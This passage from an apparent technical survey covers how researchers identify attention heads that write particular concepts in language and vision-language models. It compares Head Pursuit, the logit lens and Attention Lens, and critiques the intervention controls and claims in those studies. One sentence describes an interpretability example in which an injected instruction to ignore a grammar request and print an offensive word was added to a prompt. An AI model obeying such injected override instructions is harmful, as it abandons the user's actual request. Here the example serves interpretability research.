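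| Layer 25, head 14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |

The lens spends most of its first list on variants of one word, just as the toy ranking did with "dog" and "puppy". (The repeated "American" is presumably two tokens that differ in a leading space.)

To rank heads for a concept, the researchers keep only the dictionary rows for a list of words, such as colour names, and rerun the algorithm, typically for 50 iterations. A head's score is the share of its variance that the approximation explains. In the toy example, "dog" alone explains 85% of the total squared length of the head's outputs, and "dog" and "cat" together explain all of it.

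This score doesn't depend on the size of a head's output, so a head that writes very little can still rank first. A longer list also explains more of any head's variance, which makes scores from lists of different lengths hard to compare. If a list has fewer than 50 tokens, the algorithm can use all of them. The score then measures how much of the head's output lies in the space the list spans, and the order in which the algorithm chose the tokens doesn't affect it.

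### Tests on a text-only model

Basile and colleagues tested their rankings by flipping the sign of the selected heads' outputs and measuring the effect on the model's answers. For Mistral-7B, they ranked heads on country names using TriviaQA's training questions and tested the model on separate questions, of which just over 6% have a country as the answer. Flipping eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on the country questions, while performance on the others declined more gradually. Flipping random heads had little effect.

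By contrast, flipping the heads with the highest mean logits for country names hurt the country questions and all the other questions equally. These heads mattered for answering trivia but were not specific to countries. This is expected, because a head can get a high mean logit by strongly promoting any likely kind of answer.

The gap was less consistent in a second test, on offensive language. Flipping 32 heads chosen with Head Pursuit reduced toxic responses to one set of prompts to 49% of their usual number, compared with 68% for heads chosen with the logit lens. With eight heads, the logit lens did slightly better, at 81% compared with 83%.

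### Tests on vision-language models

For VLMs, Basile and colleagues average each head's output over the image patches before running the algorithm. The ranking therefore shows which concepts a head writes into the image tokens and excludes its output at the answer position. A head that moves "dog" from the image to the answer position could rank low. Averaging may also dilute a concept that appears in only a few patches. The intervention, however, rescales the selected heads at every position, so a change in the answer could come from their outputs at the image tokens or later in the sequence.

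The main experiments use LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose language model is a version of Mistral-7B. The researchers give the model a list of class names, ask it to choose one, and count only exact matches as correct. The table shows accuracy after they flipped 32 heads, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. For randomly chosen heads, it shows the median of ten draws.

| Dataset | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
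|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

Head Pursuit had a clear advantage over the lens on textures and satellite images, but very little on digits and aerial scenes. With only eight heads flipped, the gap was wider on some datasets. MNIST accuracy fell to 69% of normal with the heads Head Pursuit chose and did not change with those the lens chose. On traffic signs, accuracy fell to 1% with Head Pursuit's heads and 48% with the lens's. The advantage on textures disappeared because flipping eight heads from either method had almost no effect.

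Flipping a head is a harsher test than removing it, because a head that pushed towards "three" then pushes against it. A collapse in accuracy therefore shows that the head can influence the answer, but not how much the model normally depends on it. Accuracy also falls if the model gives an answer that is not on the list, since only exact matches count.

Basile and colleagues found substantial overlap between the heads selected for the two digit datasets, and between those selected for the two datasets of overhead images. They measured overlap as the number of heads two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Intervening on heads selected for one dataset also did more harm on related datasets. For example, intervening on digit heads made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, which the researchers attribute to the numbers on many signs. This is some of the better evidence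 that the ranking finds heads for a concept, since the digit datasets look nothing like photographs of roads.

For captions, the researchers used Flickr30k photographs and lists of colour, sentiment and quantity words. They flipped heads to suppress these words, or multiplied the heads' outputs by five to encourage them. The table shows how often the words appeared relative to the model's normal captions.

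| Intervention | Heads chosen by | Colours | Sentiments | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads flipped | Head Pursuit | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Logit lens | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| | Random | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| 32 heads multiplied by 5 | Head Pursuit | 2.44 | 4.57 | 1.61 |
| | Logit lens | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| | Random | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

Here the lens-selected heads did much worse than those selected by Head Pursuit. Head Pursuit also kept the captions close to normal. With 16 heads flipped, CIDEr, a score for similarity to human-written captions, remained at 83% or more of its usual value. "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" lost only the word "pink". However, counting words does not show whether they are accurate. Amplifying quantity heads changed a caption about two women walking dogs to one about three people walking two dogs, so at least one caption was wrong.

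Basile and colleagues repeated the experiments on LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Results for the larger LLaVA closely matched those for the smaller one. In the other two models, which have fewer heads, flipping eight heads usually worked better for captions than flipping 16 or 32. Flipping more heads could break the captions altogether. When 32 random heads were flipped in Gemma 3, colour words fell to 27% of normal, but the CIDEr caption score also fell to 25%, so the drop in colour words is not evidence about colour heads. Flipping the 32 heads that Head Pursuit selected for colour did not reduce colour words at all.

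The researchers name two main limits of the ranking. It assumes that a head's output is a linear combination of word vectors, which may miss nonlinear structure. It also depends on the word list, and an incomplete or noisy list can make the ranking pick the wrong heads. With Gemma 3, sentiment words made up of several tokens would have led the algorithm to heads that specialise in single letters, so the researchers had to restrict the list to single-token words.

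### Attention Lens, an earlier approach

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues tried to improve the readout itself with *Attention Lens*, two years before Head Pursuit. They suspected that the unembedding matrix decodes head outputs poorly because training fits it only to the final residual stream. They trained a separate matrix, called a lens, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small to bring the decoded head output as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

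In one example, they asked the model to correct the grammar of a sentence, and the lens for head 8 in layer 9 returned mostly punctuation and common short words. When they added an instruction to ignore the request and print "Nazi", the list filled with words such as "German" and "Holocaust". They left a quantitative evaluation to future work. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, a master's thesis that includes the tool, warns that trained decoders in general may pick up information that only correlates with what the model does, so their readings need checking by intervention. A lens that learns to imitate the final prediction seems especially open to this problem, since it could return a word that the head does nothing to promote.

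The same design would need too many parameters and too much compute for most VLMs. Each lens had about 38 million parameters, so all the lenses together had 5.5 billion, while the model itself had only about 160 million. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for the 12 lenses in each layer, or about 14,400 hours for all of them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one lens would need $3{,}584 \times 152{,}064$ parameters, or 545 million. Lenses for all 784 heads would need 427 billion, around sixty times the size of the model. Head Pursuit needs no training because it uses the model's own unembedding matrix for every head.

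### Controls for a ranking

Some head always comes first in a ranking, even if no head has anything to do with the concept. One precaution is to rank heads on some images and test them on others, as Basile and colleagues did with their trivia questions. Ranking the heads separately on each half of the data also shows how stable the ranking is.

Rankings based on attention appear to be very stable in this sense. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly they attend to the part of the image a question is about. The rankings from two random halves of the data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, found nearly the same top 20 heads with five to ten images as with 200. Rankings based on words need a separate test of stability.

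A stable ranking can still depend heavily on how one sets it up. When Kadir and Sonntag changed only the positions from which they measured attention, a median of 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same, compared with 84 when they changed the collection of images. They got their clearest results by measuring attention from the words of the question, whereas Park, Choi and colleagues found the most important heads by measuring it from the tokens of the model's answer. The tasks may explain this difference, since Kadir and Sonntag asked for a single letter and Park, Choi and colleagues asked for the coordinates of a box. Head Pursuit averages over image patches, which is also a choice of position, and a ranking at the answer position could look quite different.

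Whether heads are ranked by attention or by output also matters. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, gave four VLMs prompts with several images and a question about one of them. They ranked heads by attention to the right image, and also by how well a small trained network could use the head's output to pick that image out of 1,200 held-out candidates. The top 100 heads in the two rankings had only 35 to 47 in common. Disabling these shared heads harmed the models' answers most consistently, which is a reason to check a readout ranking against attention before relying on it.

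Random heads are the baseline for any intervention, but they should come from the same layers as the selected heads, because disturbing some layers does more damage than disturbing others. Basile and colleagues match the number of heads in each layer and exclude the selected heads. This exclusion can affect the baseline. In one of their toxicity tests, flipping 32 random heads increased toxic responses by 13%, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* suggests that these draws included only non-toxic heads.

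Comparing a selected set of heads with a single random set is not enough, because results vary widely between random sets. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend either to the correct part of an image or to a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. For single random sets from matching layers, this difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets clearly beat its random counterparts. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$. With ten draws, as in Head Pursuit, it can't go below 0.09. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.004 with 250.

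Comparing against random heads doesn't address circularity, though. Head Pursuit selects heads that write colour words, flips them and then counts colour words, so some reduction is almost guaranteed. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) addresses the same objection for text models that retrieve facts from a long passage. Replacing the outputs of the 50 top-ranked heads with averages reduced performance to nearly zero in most models. Replacing those of the lowest-ranked heads did about as little harm as replacing those of random heads, although the lowest-ranked heads' contributions to the answer's logit were as large in absolute size as those of the top-ranked heads. The size of a contribution alone doesn't explain the damage. This comparison is weaker if the low-ranked heads lower the answer's logit, because removing them would then raise it.

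A competing word list tests whether heads are specific to a concept. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to broader functions, for example by disabling heads associated with recalling language knowledge and testing the recall of visual knowledge. Even if two concepts select different heads, those heads may not be specific to either concept. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the heads that mattered most for classifying objects overlapped little with those for locating them, yet disabling the classification heads still badly harmed localisation. For the dog question, one could rank heads on a list of animals and on an equally long list of vehicles, then flip each set and test the model on photographs of both. If flipping the animal heads harms both kinds of answer equally, those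 heads are not specific to animals.

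## What heads write at the answer position

A ranking of heads identifies those that favour an answer, but it doesn't show at which layer that answer starts to score highest. To find that layer, researchers apply the logit lens to the whole residual stream at the answer position after each layer. They can then divide the change each layer makes between its heads and its MLP.

### The right word's lead, layer by layer

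Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tracked the lead of the right word in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google. They call this lead the truth margin:

$$M_\ell = z_\ell(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_\ell(y).$$

Here $z_\ell(y)$ is the lens's logit for token $y$ after layer $\ell$, and $y^*$ is the first token of the right answer. Suppose the question is "Is there a dog in the image?" and the lens gives "Yes" a logit of 7, "No" a logit of 5 and every other token less. The margin is 2 if there is a dog and −2 if there isn't. The main results come from yes-or-no questions like this one in POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that aren't there.

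| Model | Layers | Layer where right and wrong answers differ most | Highest average margin | MLP share | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 24 | 9.20 (layer 31) | 82.1% | 0.72 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 14 | 10.85 (layer 14) | 47.6% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 27 | 8.40 (layer 27) | 68.2% | 0.63 |

(Layers count from zero, so layer 31 is the last in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 27 the last in Qwen2-VL.)

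*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures. All seven of the first paper's authors are also on the second, and both papers link to the same code, so these are one set of results rather than an independent replication.

The third column shows the layer where the average margin differs most between questions the model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong. If the margin averaged −1 in the first group and −4 in the second, the gap would be 3, but the right word would trail in both. In LLaVA-1.5, this gap peaks at layer 24, while the margin itself peaks at the last layer.

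LLaVA-1.5's margin changes little through layer 16, and the two groups begin to separate around layer 21. An appendix to both papers lists values of −0.85 to −2.27 for layers 21 to 28, then +2.61 at layer 30 and +9.20 at layer 31. If these are changes in the margin, as the appendix says, the right word's margin was shrinking around layer 24. If they are the margins themselves, as the +9.20 suggests, another word scored higher than the right one there. PaliGemma's margin peaks earlier and then partly declines, and Qwen2-VL's rises and falls several times.

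AUROC, the last column, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The margin does better than the model's confidence in its answer, which reaches 0.53 to 0.55. A small classifier that Mann and colleagues trained on the residual stream of a single layer does much better than the margin for LLaVA-1.5 (0.96) and Qwen2-VL (0.97), but only slightly better for PaliGemma (0.74).

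The margin's AUROC is hard to interpret. At the last layer the lens reproduces the model's actual output, so for a one-word answer a positive margin means that the answer is correct, and the margin should separate correct from wrong answers almost perfectly. Yet Qwen2-VL, whose margin peaks at its last layer, has the lowest AUROC of the three. The AUROC may come from another layer, or the scored token may often differ from the one the model outputs, for instance in capitalization. Users also can't detect wrong answers with the margin, because computing it requires the right answer.

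### How much of the lead comes from MLPs

Mann and colleagues attribute 47.6% to 82.1% of the margin's growth at the layers in the third column to MLPs. They conclude that MLPs contribute most of the margin, although attention contributes slightly more in PaliGemma.

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Write $a_\ell$ for the summed output of a layer's heads, $m_\ell$ for the output of its MLP and $r$ for the strongest wrong word. With the scale $s$ of the normalisation held fixed, the layer changes the lead of the right word over $r$ by

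$$\frac{(u_{y^*} - u_r) \cdot \big(g \odot (a_\ell + m_\ell)\big)}{s}.$$

The MLP's share of this change depends on the direction of $m_\ell$ as well as its length. In the toy model of Section 2, the row for "dog" minus the row for "cat" is $(1,-1,0)$. Suppose the heads write $(1,0,0)$ and the MLP writes $(2,2,1)$. The MLP's vector is three times as long, which gives it 75% of the total length, but the lead of "dog" over "cat" comes entirely from the heads. Mann and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the margin's growth in one place and as shares of the residual stream update in another. Their description of the method mentions only relative magnitudes.

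The appendix lists attention as the dominant component in layers 21 to 28 of LLaVA-1.5, with 72%, while the table above gives MLPs 82.1% at layer 24. Both figures could be correct if one covers a range of layers and the other a single layer, or if they measure different things, but they don't support a precise split between what attention and MLPs contribute.

A list of the heads that write "dog" could leave out half or more of what pushes "dog" ahead at a given layer. But an MLP at the answer position gets all its information about the photograph through heads. If the MLP turns a head's unreadable output into "dog" (Section 1), direct attribution credits the MLP, even though the head supplied the evidence.

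A large share also doesn't make a block necessary. When Mann and colleagues removed the MLP in layer 25 of Qwen2-VL, accuracy on 100 questions rose from 55% to 60%. (*Visuals Lie* gives 65% for the same test, with the same five-point gain.) Five questions are too few to show an improvement, but the model evidently didn't need that block.

### Pictures that contradict what the model knows

Ortu and colleagues studied individual heads at the answer position in the most detail. In their sentence about the howling wolf (Section 2), "moon" comes from the model's stored knowledge and "sun" from the picture.

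Their dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, adds such sentences to WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 deliberately implausible images. Two other language models rated how well the completions matched common knowledge or the oddity in the picture, with averages of 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5. Ortu and colleagues then dropped examples where the word matching the picture scored higher than the common-knowledge word even without the picture, leaving 436 examples for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma 3 12B.

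LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowers that to 17% and raises "sun" to 26%. In Gemma 3, the probability of "moon" drops more sharply, from 100% to 0.02%. Over the whole dataset, the stored-knowledge word stays ahead after the picture is added in only 27% of examples for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3.

The researchers first applied the logit lens to each layer's attention block and MLP. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention blocks tended to favour the picture's word, increasingly from about layer 15 and most strongly in the last four layers. MLPs tended to favour the stored-knowledge word, most strongly in the last layer. Gemma 3 showed the same contrast.

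Ortu and colleagues then scored each head by the share of examples in which its readout gave the stored-knowledge word the higher logit. A head with no bias toward either word would score about 50%, and with 436 examples, chance would rarely move that score by more than five points. They kept the 20 heads with the highest scores, called "knowledge heads" below, and the 20 with the lowest, called "picture heads". These 40 heads are 4% of LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads and 5% of Gemma 3's 768. In LLaVA-NeXT, knowledge heads scored 85% on average and picture heads 15%.

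Most of these heads are in the final layers, which Ortu and colleagues take as evidence that the model resolves the conflict late. The lens may contribute to this result, since late outputs are generally easier to decode. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, which used trained classifiers instead of the lens, found heads for mathematical reasoning throughout the network and heads for inference mainly in higher layers. Ortu and colleagues' score, like Head Pursuit's, also does not account for the size of a head's output.

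Attention weights give some independent support for the labels. At the last token, picture heads in LLaVA-NeXT place 61% of their attention on image tokens, compared with 29% for knowledge heads and 22% for the average head. The lens score doesn't use these weights, so selecting heads by that score did not guarantee the difference.

### Changing what those heads attend to

Ortu and colleagues rescaled the heads' attention weights at the last token to test whether the heads influence the outcome. For a chosen strength $\lambda$, they multiplied the picture heads' weights on image tokens by $1-\lambda$ and the knowledge heads' weights on text tokens by $1+\lambda$. Positive values of $\lambda$ favour stored knowledge, and negative values favour the picture.

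| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-knowledge word ahead, no intervention | 27% | 18% or 24% |
| After shifting heads towards stored knowledge | 74% | 83% |
| After shifting heads towards the picture | 16% | not stated |
| Picture heads' attention to the image | 61% | 52% |
| Knowledge heads' attention to the image | 29% | 25% |
| POPE accuracy, before and after silencing picture heads | 87%, 87% | 84%, 84% |

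(For Gemma 3 without intervention, Ortu and colleagues give 24% in describing the dataset and 18% in describing the intervention.)

The shift is large, but "ahead" means only that "moon" has a higher logit than "sun". At $\lambda = 3$, the average rank of the stored-knowledge word in LLaVA-NeXT's full vocabulary worsened from 3 to 31. The intervention pushed the picture's word down even further, so "moon" could rank above "sun" even though the model would most likely have written some other word.

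The rescaling also does more than switch heads off. At $\lambda = 1$ the picture heads receive nothing from the image. At $\lambda = 3$ their image weights are multiplied by −2, so the heads subtract twice what they would normally add, although a softmax cannot produce negative weights. Ortu and colleagues kept $\lambda$ between −3 and 3 because captions remained coherent in that range, whereas at 10 they broke down into repeated fragments.

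As a control, the researchers rescaled 100 random heads in the same way and found no substantial effect. Random heads from the same late layers would have made a stricter comparison (see Section 3). Intervening on the last three MLPs changed the results only slightly, even though the lens had shown late MLPs favouring stored knowledge. Here again, the lens readout was a poor guide to the effect of an intervention.

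The POPE result in the table bears on whether picture heads simply carry visual information of every kind. Blocking their attention to the image left accuracy unchanged in both models, while removing the image reduced it to chance (50%). Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model uses these heads specifically when the picture conflicts with its knowledge.

That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The POPE control used $\lambda = 1$ on the picture heads only, a milder intervention than the one that produced the 74%. POPE also asks for "yes" or "no", so heads that name things might contribute little there. Other heads may also carry enough information about the image to make up for the loss. A closer control would use the same sentences with ordinary pictures, such as a wolf howling at the moon. If the picture heads then wrote "moon", they would be naming what the picture shows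 whether or not it conflicts with anything.

The heads seem to generalise to other conflicts. Ortu and colleagues repeated the selection on Visual CounterFact, a dataset of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. Of the 20 picture heads, 13 were the same as before in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The knowledge heads were less stable, with an overlap of 10.

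### The parts of the picture they use

Ortu and colleagues next tested whether the picture heads attend to the part of the image that causes the conflict. They ranked patches by the attention these heads gave them and set the top patches' image tokens to zero. When they removed 10% to 30% of the patches, LLaVA-NeXT put the stored-knowledge word ahead much more often, and the rate leveled off near 80%. Removing patches chosen by gradients, which measure how sensitive the word's logit is to each image token, had a smaller effect, and removing random patches had very little.

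For 20 images they also outlined the odd object, such as oranges on an operating table, and compared the attention on it with the attention on the background. In Gemma 3 the picture heads gave a patch on the object 4.41 times as much attention as a background patch in the median image. The ratio was 1.74 for the gradient method and 0.92 for random heads. In LLaVA-NeXT the advantage over gradients was small, at 2.05 against 1.88. The results varied widely between images. In a quarter of the images, Gemma 3's ratio was 1.09 or lower, so the heads gave the object little or no more attention than the background.

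These tests show that the heads often attend to the relevant evidence, but not that the evidence reaches the answer through them, because deleting a patch hides it from every other head as well. Ortu and colleagues suggest that visual information passes directly to the last token in late layers, with little processing in between. By then, however, the image tokens have been through most of the network, and the information the heads collect from them may already be close to a word (Section 5).

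### Captions and retrieved text

The conflict can also be between two parts of the input. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models mismatched images and captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked what was in the picture or what the caption said. They examined both layers and heads without using the logit lens.

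After the early layers, linear classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could easily recover both the picture's label and the caption's label, whichever one the question asked for, so the models' failures didn't come from missing information. How the vectors clustered was a better indicator. When the last layer's vectors clustered more by the picture's label than by the caption's, the model tended to answer from the picture. Across models, datasets and questions, the difference in clustering correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

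Hua and colleagues multiplied each head's output at the last prompt token by a constant between −10 and 10 to see which answer became more frequent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B they found "promotion heads", which favour either the picture or the caption regardless of the question, and "router heads", which favour whichever source the question is about. Amplifying one router head, head 14 in layer 11, improved answers about both sources on nearly every dataset they tried.

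Layer 11 is early in a 28-layer model, well before the final layers where the logit lens found most of the heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3. The models and tasks differ, but the method could also explain the difference in depth. A router head could write something like "use the picture", which later heads act on, rather than "dog" or "cat". Its readout might then contain no relevant word, and a ranking based on the lens would miss it.

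In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied conflicts between a model's memory and a supplied text. In one test, they gave the model a false statement about a painting, followed by either the painting's name or a picture of it, and asked for the artist. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from memory in 4% of cases when given the name and 52% when given the picture. The difference was larger when Gemma 3 12B was asked which country a building was in: it answered from memory in 2% of cases with the name and 83% with the picture. Gemma 3 27B showed little difference on any question.

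This need not contradict the wolf example, where the picture contained the unusual fact and overrode memory. Here the unusual fact is in the text, and the picture only identifies what the question is about.

Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference between pictures and names by intervening on whole layers, not individual heads. Disabling early MLPs at the picture's positions made the model rely more on the supplied text, which suggests that these MLPs retrieve the remembered fact. When the model read a name, blocking attention from the name to the false statement pushed the answer back towards memory. Restoring the MLPs' normal outputs while keeping the attention blocked largely cancelled this shift, so attention seems to influence the answer mainly by stopping MLPs from retrieving the fact. With a picture, the model takes more layers to identify the subject, and the suppression comes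 too late.

A head readout at the answer position would show almost none of this, because the decisive step happens earlier in the sequence and the heads involved matter for what they prevent an MLP from writing.

### Right answers that appear and then fade

In some wrong answers, the right word seems to gain in the middle layers and then fall behind. Mann and colleagues give an example from PaliGemma, which answers "No" when asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a dog that clearly is wearing one. In the lens readout, "Yes" gains through layer 10 but falls back by layer 14, where "No" leads by 9.57.

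Taken literally, the lead of 9.57 at layer 14 means that "No" is about 14,000 times as probable as "Yes", but the model's final probability for "No" is only 54.6%. Either the last few layers removed almost all of this lead, or the lens exaggerated it. In both cases, the middle-layer reading is a poor measure of the model's final confidence.

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The task was to judge which dot a line would hit if extended, and the right answer was "1". The researchers started the model's reply with a fixed phrase and read the probabilities of the digits at each of the 64 layers, in ten trials per phrase. After "The line would hit the", "1" was the most likely digit in layers 35 to 45, at 40% to 50%. Later layers replaced it with "5", the kind of mistake people make.

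The digit "1" also rose in the same layers after the phrase "The topmost dot is the", which doesn't require any judgement about the line. Its early lead might reflect an association between the top dot and the number one rather than a judgement about the line. Pictures in which the right answer is another digit would help separate these two explanations.

A fall in the correct option's probability doesn't by itself show that the model had found the right answer earlier. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined 200 questions with one short correct option and three long wrong ones. In the 144 questions where the model chose a long option, layers 20 to 28 reduced the correct option's probability to 0.10 and raised each long option's to an average of 0.31. All four options had started near 0.25, which is chance, so there was no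 sign that the correct option had ever been ahead.

A text-only study, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), has stronger evidence that the information was present. It tested language models on counting characters, and trained classifiers could recover the right count from the models' internal vectors. The lens showed late layers increasingly lowering the right count's probability, mostly through the MLP in the final layer. Still, recovering the count with a classifier doesn't prove that the model had selected it as an answer.

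Information can also become harder to decode because the model has moved on to another step. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and asked what the person would see (*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classifiers recovered the person's direction increasingly well up to about layer 20, then less well. Yang and colleagues intervened on the connections between components and found middle-to-late heads that gather candidate answers and others that choose between them. They interpret the decline as a change from tracking the direction to choosing an answer. The prompts contained no images, so the same sequence may not hold for visual questions.

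### "The model knew the answer at layer 24"

Mann and colleagues conclude in *Visuals Lie* that correctness emerges in LLaVA-1.5 before the model selects its final answer, because the gap between right and wrong answers peaks at layer 24. Showing that the model knew the answer at that layer would require several kinds of evidence that the gap doesn't provide.

The right word should lead at layer 24 in individual examples, but the reported gap is a difference between group averages, and the values for layers 21 to 28 suggest that the right word was falling or behind. The gap could also reflect question difficulty. A large, clear dog may produce a higher margin at every layer than a dog half hidden behind a sofa, even if the model settles on both answers only at the very end.

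The reading should also depend on the picture. A lens that always favours "Yes" is right on every yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, so one would have to ask the same question about pictures with and without a dog and check that the leading word changes. The answer should also be the only one that can be recovered from the vectors, but Hua and colleagues could recover both "dog" and "cat" from the same vectors.

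The later layers should then use the information in the layer-24 vector at the answer position. A direct test would copy this vector into a run with a different picture and check whether the answer changes to match it (Section 8 discusses such tests). Mann and colleagues disabled selected coordinates of the residual stream in six layers of LLaVA-1.5, but not in layer 24. Their clearest effect came from disabling five coordinates at layer 31, which reduced the number of correct answers by four out of 200.

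If the answer were settled at layer 24, cutting the answer position off from the image after that layer shouldn't change it. The results of Ortu and colleagues suggest otherwise for LLaVA-NeXT, which also has 32 layers. Its picture heads are mostly in the final layers, where they still draw on the image, and changing their attention changes which of the two words ranks higher. Those examples involve a conflict, and the answer for an ordinary photograph of a dog might be settled earlier. For LLaVA-1.5, the published data support only the narrower claim that layer 24 is where the lens best distinguishes, on average, the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

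## Reading image tokens, and building a lens from head weights

The picture heads in Section 4 collect information from image tokens late in the network, so their output depends on what those tokens contain by then. Researchers examine those contents by applying the logit lens to the residual stream at the image tokens. There is less reason to expect readable words there than at the answer position, because training doesn't usually require the model to predict anything at an image token (Section 2).

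### First readings in LLaVA

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* tested which of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens hold information about an object before trying to read them. The researchers selected 4,318 simple COCO images, each with one small object that the model could name until noise covered it. They replaced some image tokens with an average image token, then asked the model to describe the picture or say whether it contained the object. For 100 hand-picked images, they also asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

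| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Information about an object is therefore mostly in the tokens on and around it. The nonzero percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that these two tests used only about 40 images. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern with larger drops.

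When Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to each image token, many tokens in the late layers decoded to words describing their patch of the image. For a patterned sweater, the words included "pattern" and "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". The result surprised the researchers, but their evidence consists of case studies, and they don't report how many tokens were readable.

They also blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position of the prompt. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy on the open questions to 82% of normal, and blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 67% of normal. The model takes information directly from these tokens, but it can often answer without doing so.

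*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang et al., 2025) used such readings to find hallucinated objects. According to *Preserving Localized Patch Semantics in VLMs* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026), the method computes the probability of an object's name at every image token and takes the maximum over all layers. This gives a map of where the object seems to be, and the highest value on the map serves as the model's confidence that the object is present. If the model mentions a dog but "dog" has a low probability at every image token, the dog is probably a hallucination. Jiang and colleagues then edited the model's internal vectors to remove hallucinated objects.

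### Heads that transcribe text

Feucht and colleagues used a different method to read image tokens, starting from the heads that models use to read text in pictures. Text makes a head easy to score because the printed word "bird" has one correct transcription, whereas a photograph of a bird could reasonably make a head favour "bird", "animal" or "feathers".

The researchers pasted random English words onto photographs from ImageNet and asked Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B to transcribe them. The models got 80% to 93% of the words right. The researchers used photographs because the two Qwen models got only 5% to 7% right on plain white backgrounds. They then scored every head by the average probability its readout gave to the pasted word over 1,024 images. The highest-scoring heads were concentrated in the late layers.

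To test whether transcription depends on these heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at every position with averages over 1,000 examples. Doing this to the top 10% of heads (45 in Qwen3-VL-2B and 115 in Qwen3-VL-8B) destroyed transcription in all four models. Doing it to the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage, so depth alone doesn't explain the result.

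The heads also respond to things other than text. In one picture, the two highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-VL-2B attended to a subtitle when the prompt was for a transcription, to a mouse when the question was about the animal, and to a lifesaver when the question was about its colour. When the researchers forced the top 10% of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers" (Section 1), and when they forced the heads to attend to a branch, it produced "branch". The researchers therefore call these heads "verbalization heads".

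The heads may have existed in some form before the model learned to process images. Researchers had already found 11 "filter heads" in Qwen3-1.7B, the text model inside Qwen3-VL-2B. These heads retrieve items from earlier text that match a request. Six of them are among the 45 verbalization heads, compared with about one expected by chance. There is also a modest overlap with gaze heads (Section 8).

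It is less clear whether the model relies on verbalization heads to answer ordinary visual questions. Disabling them in Qwen3-VL-2B did not affect yes-or-no or numerical answers on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. It harmed other answers, such as naming a type of food, only slightly more than disabling random heads did. The model therefore seems able to answer many questions without these heads, even though they can put an image token into words.

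### From heads to a lens

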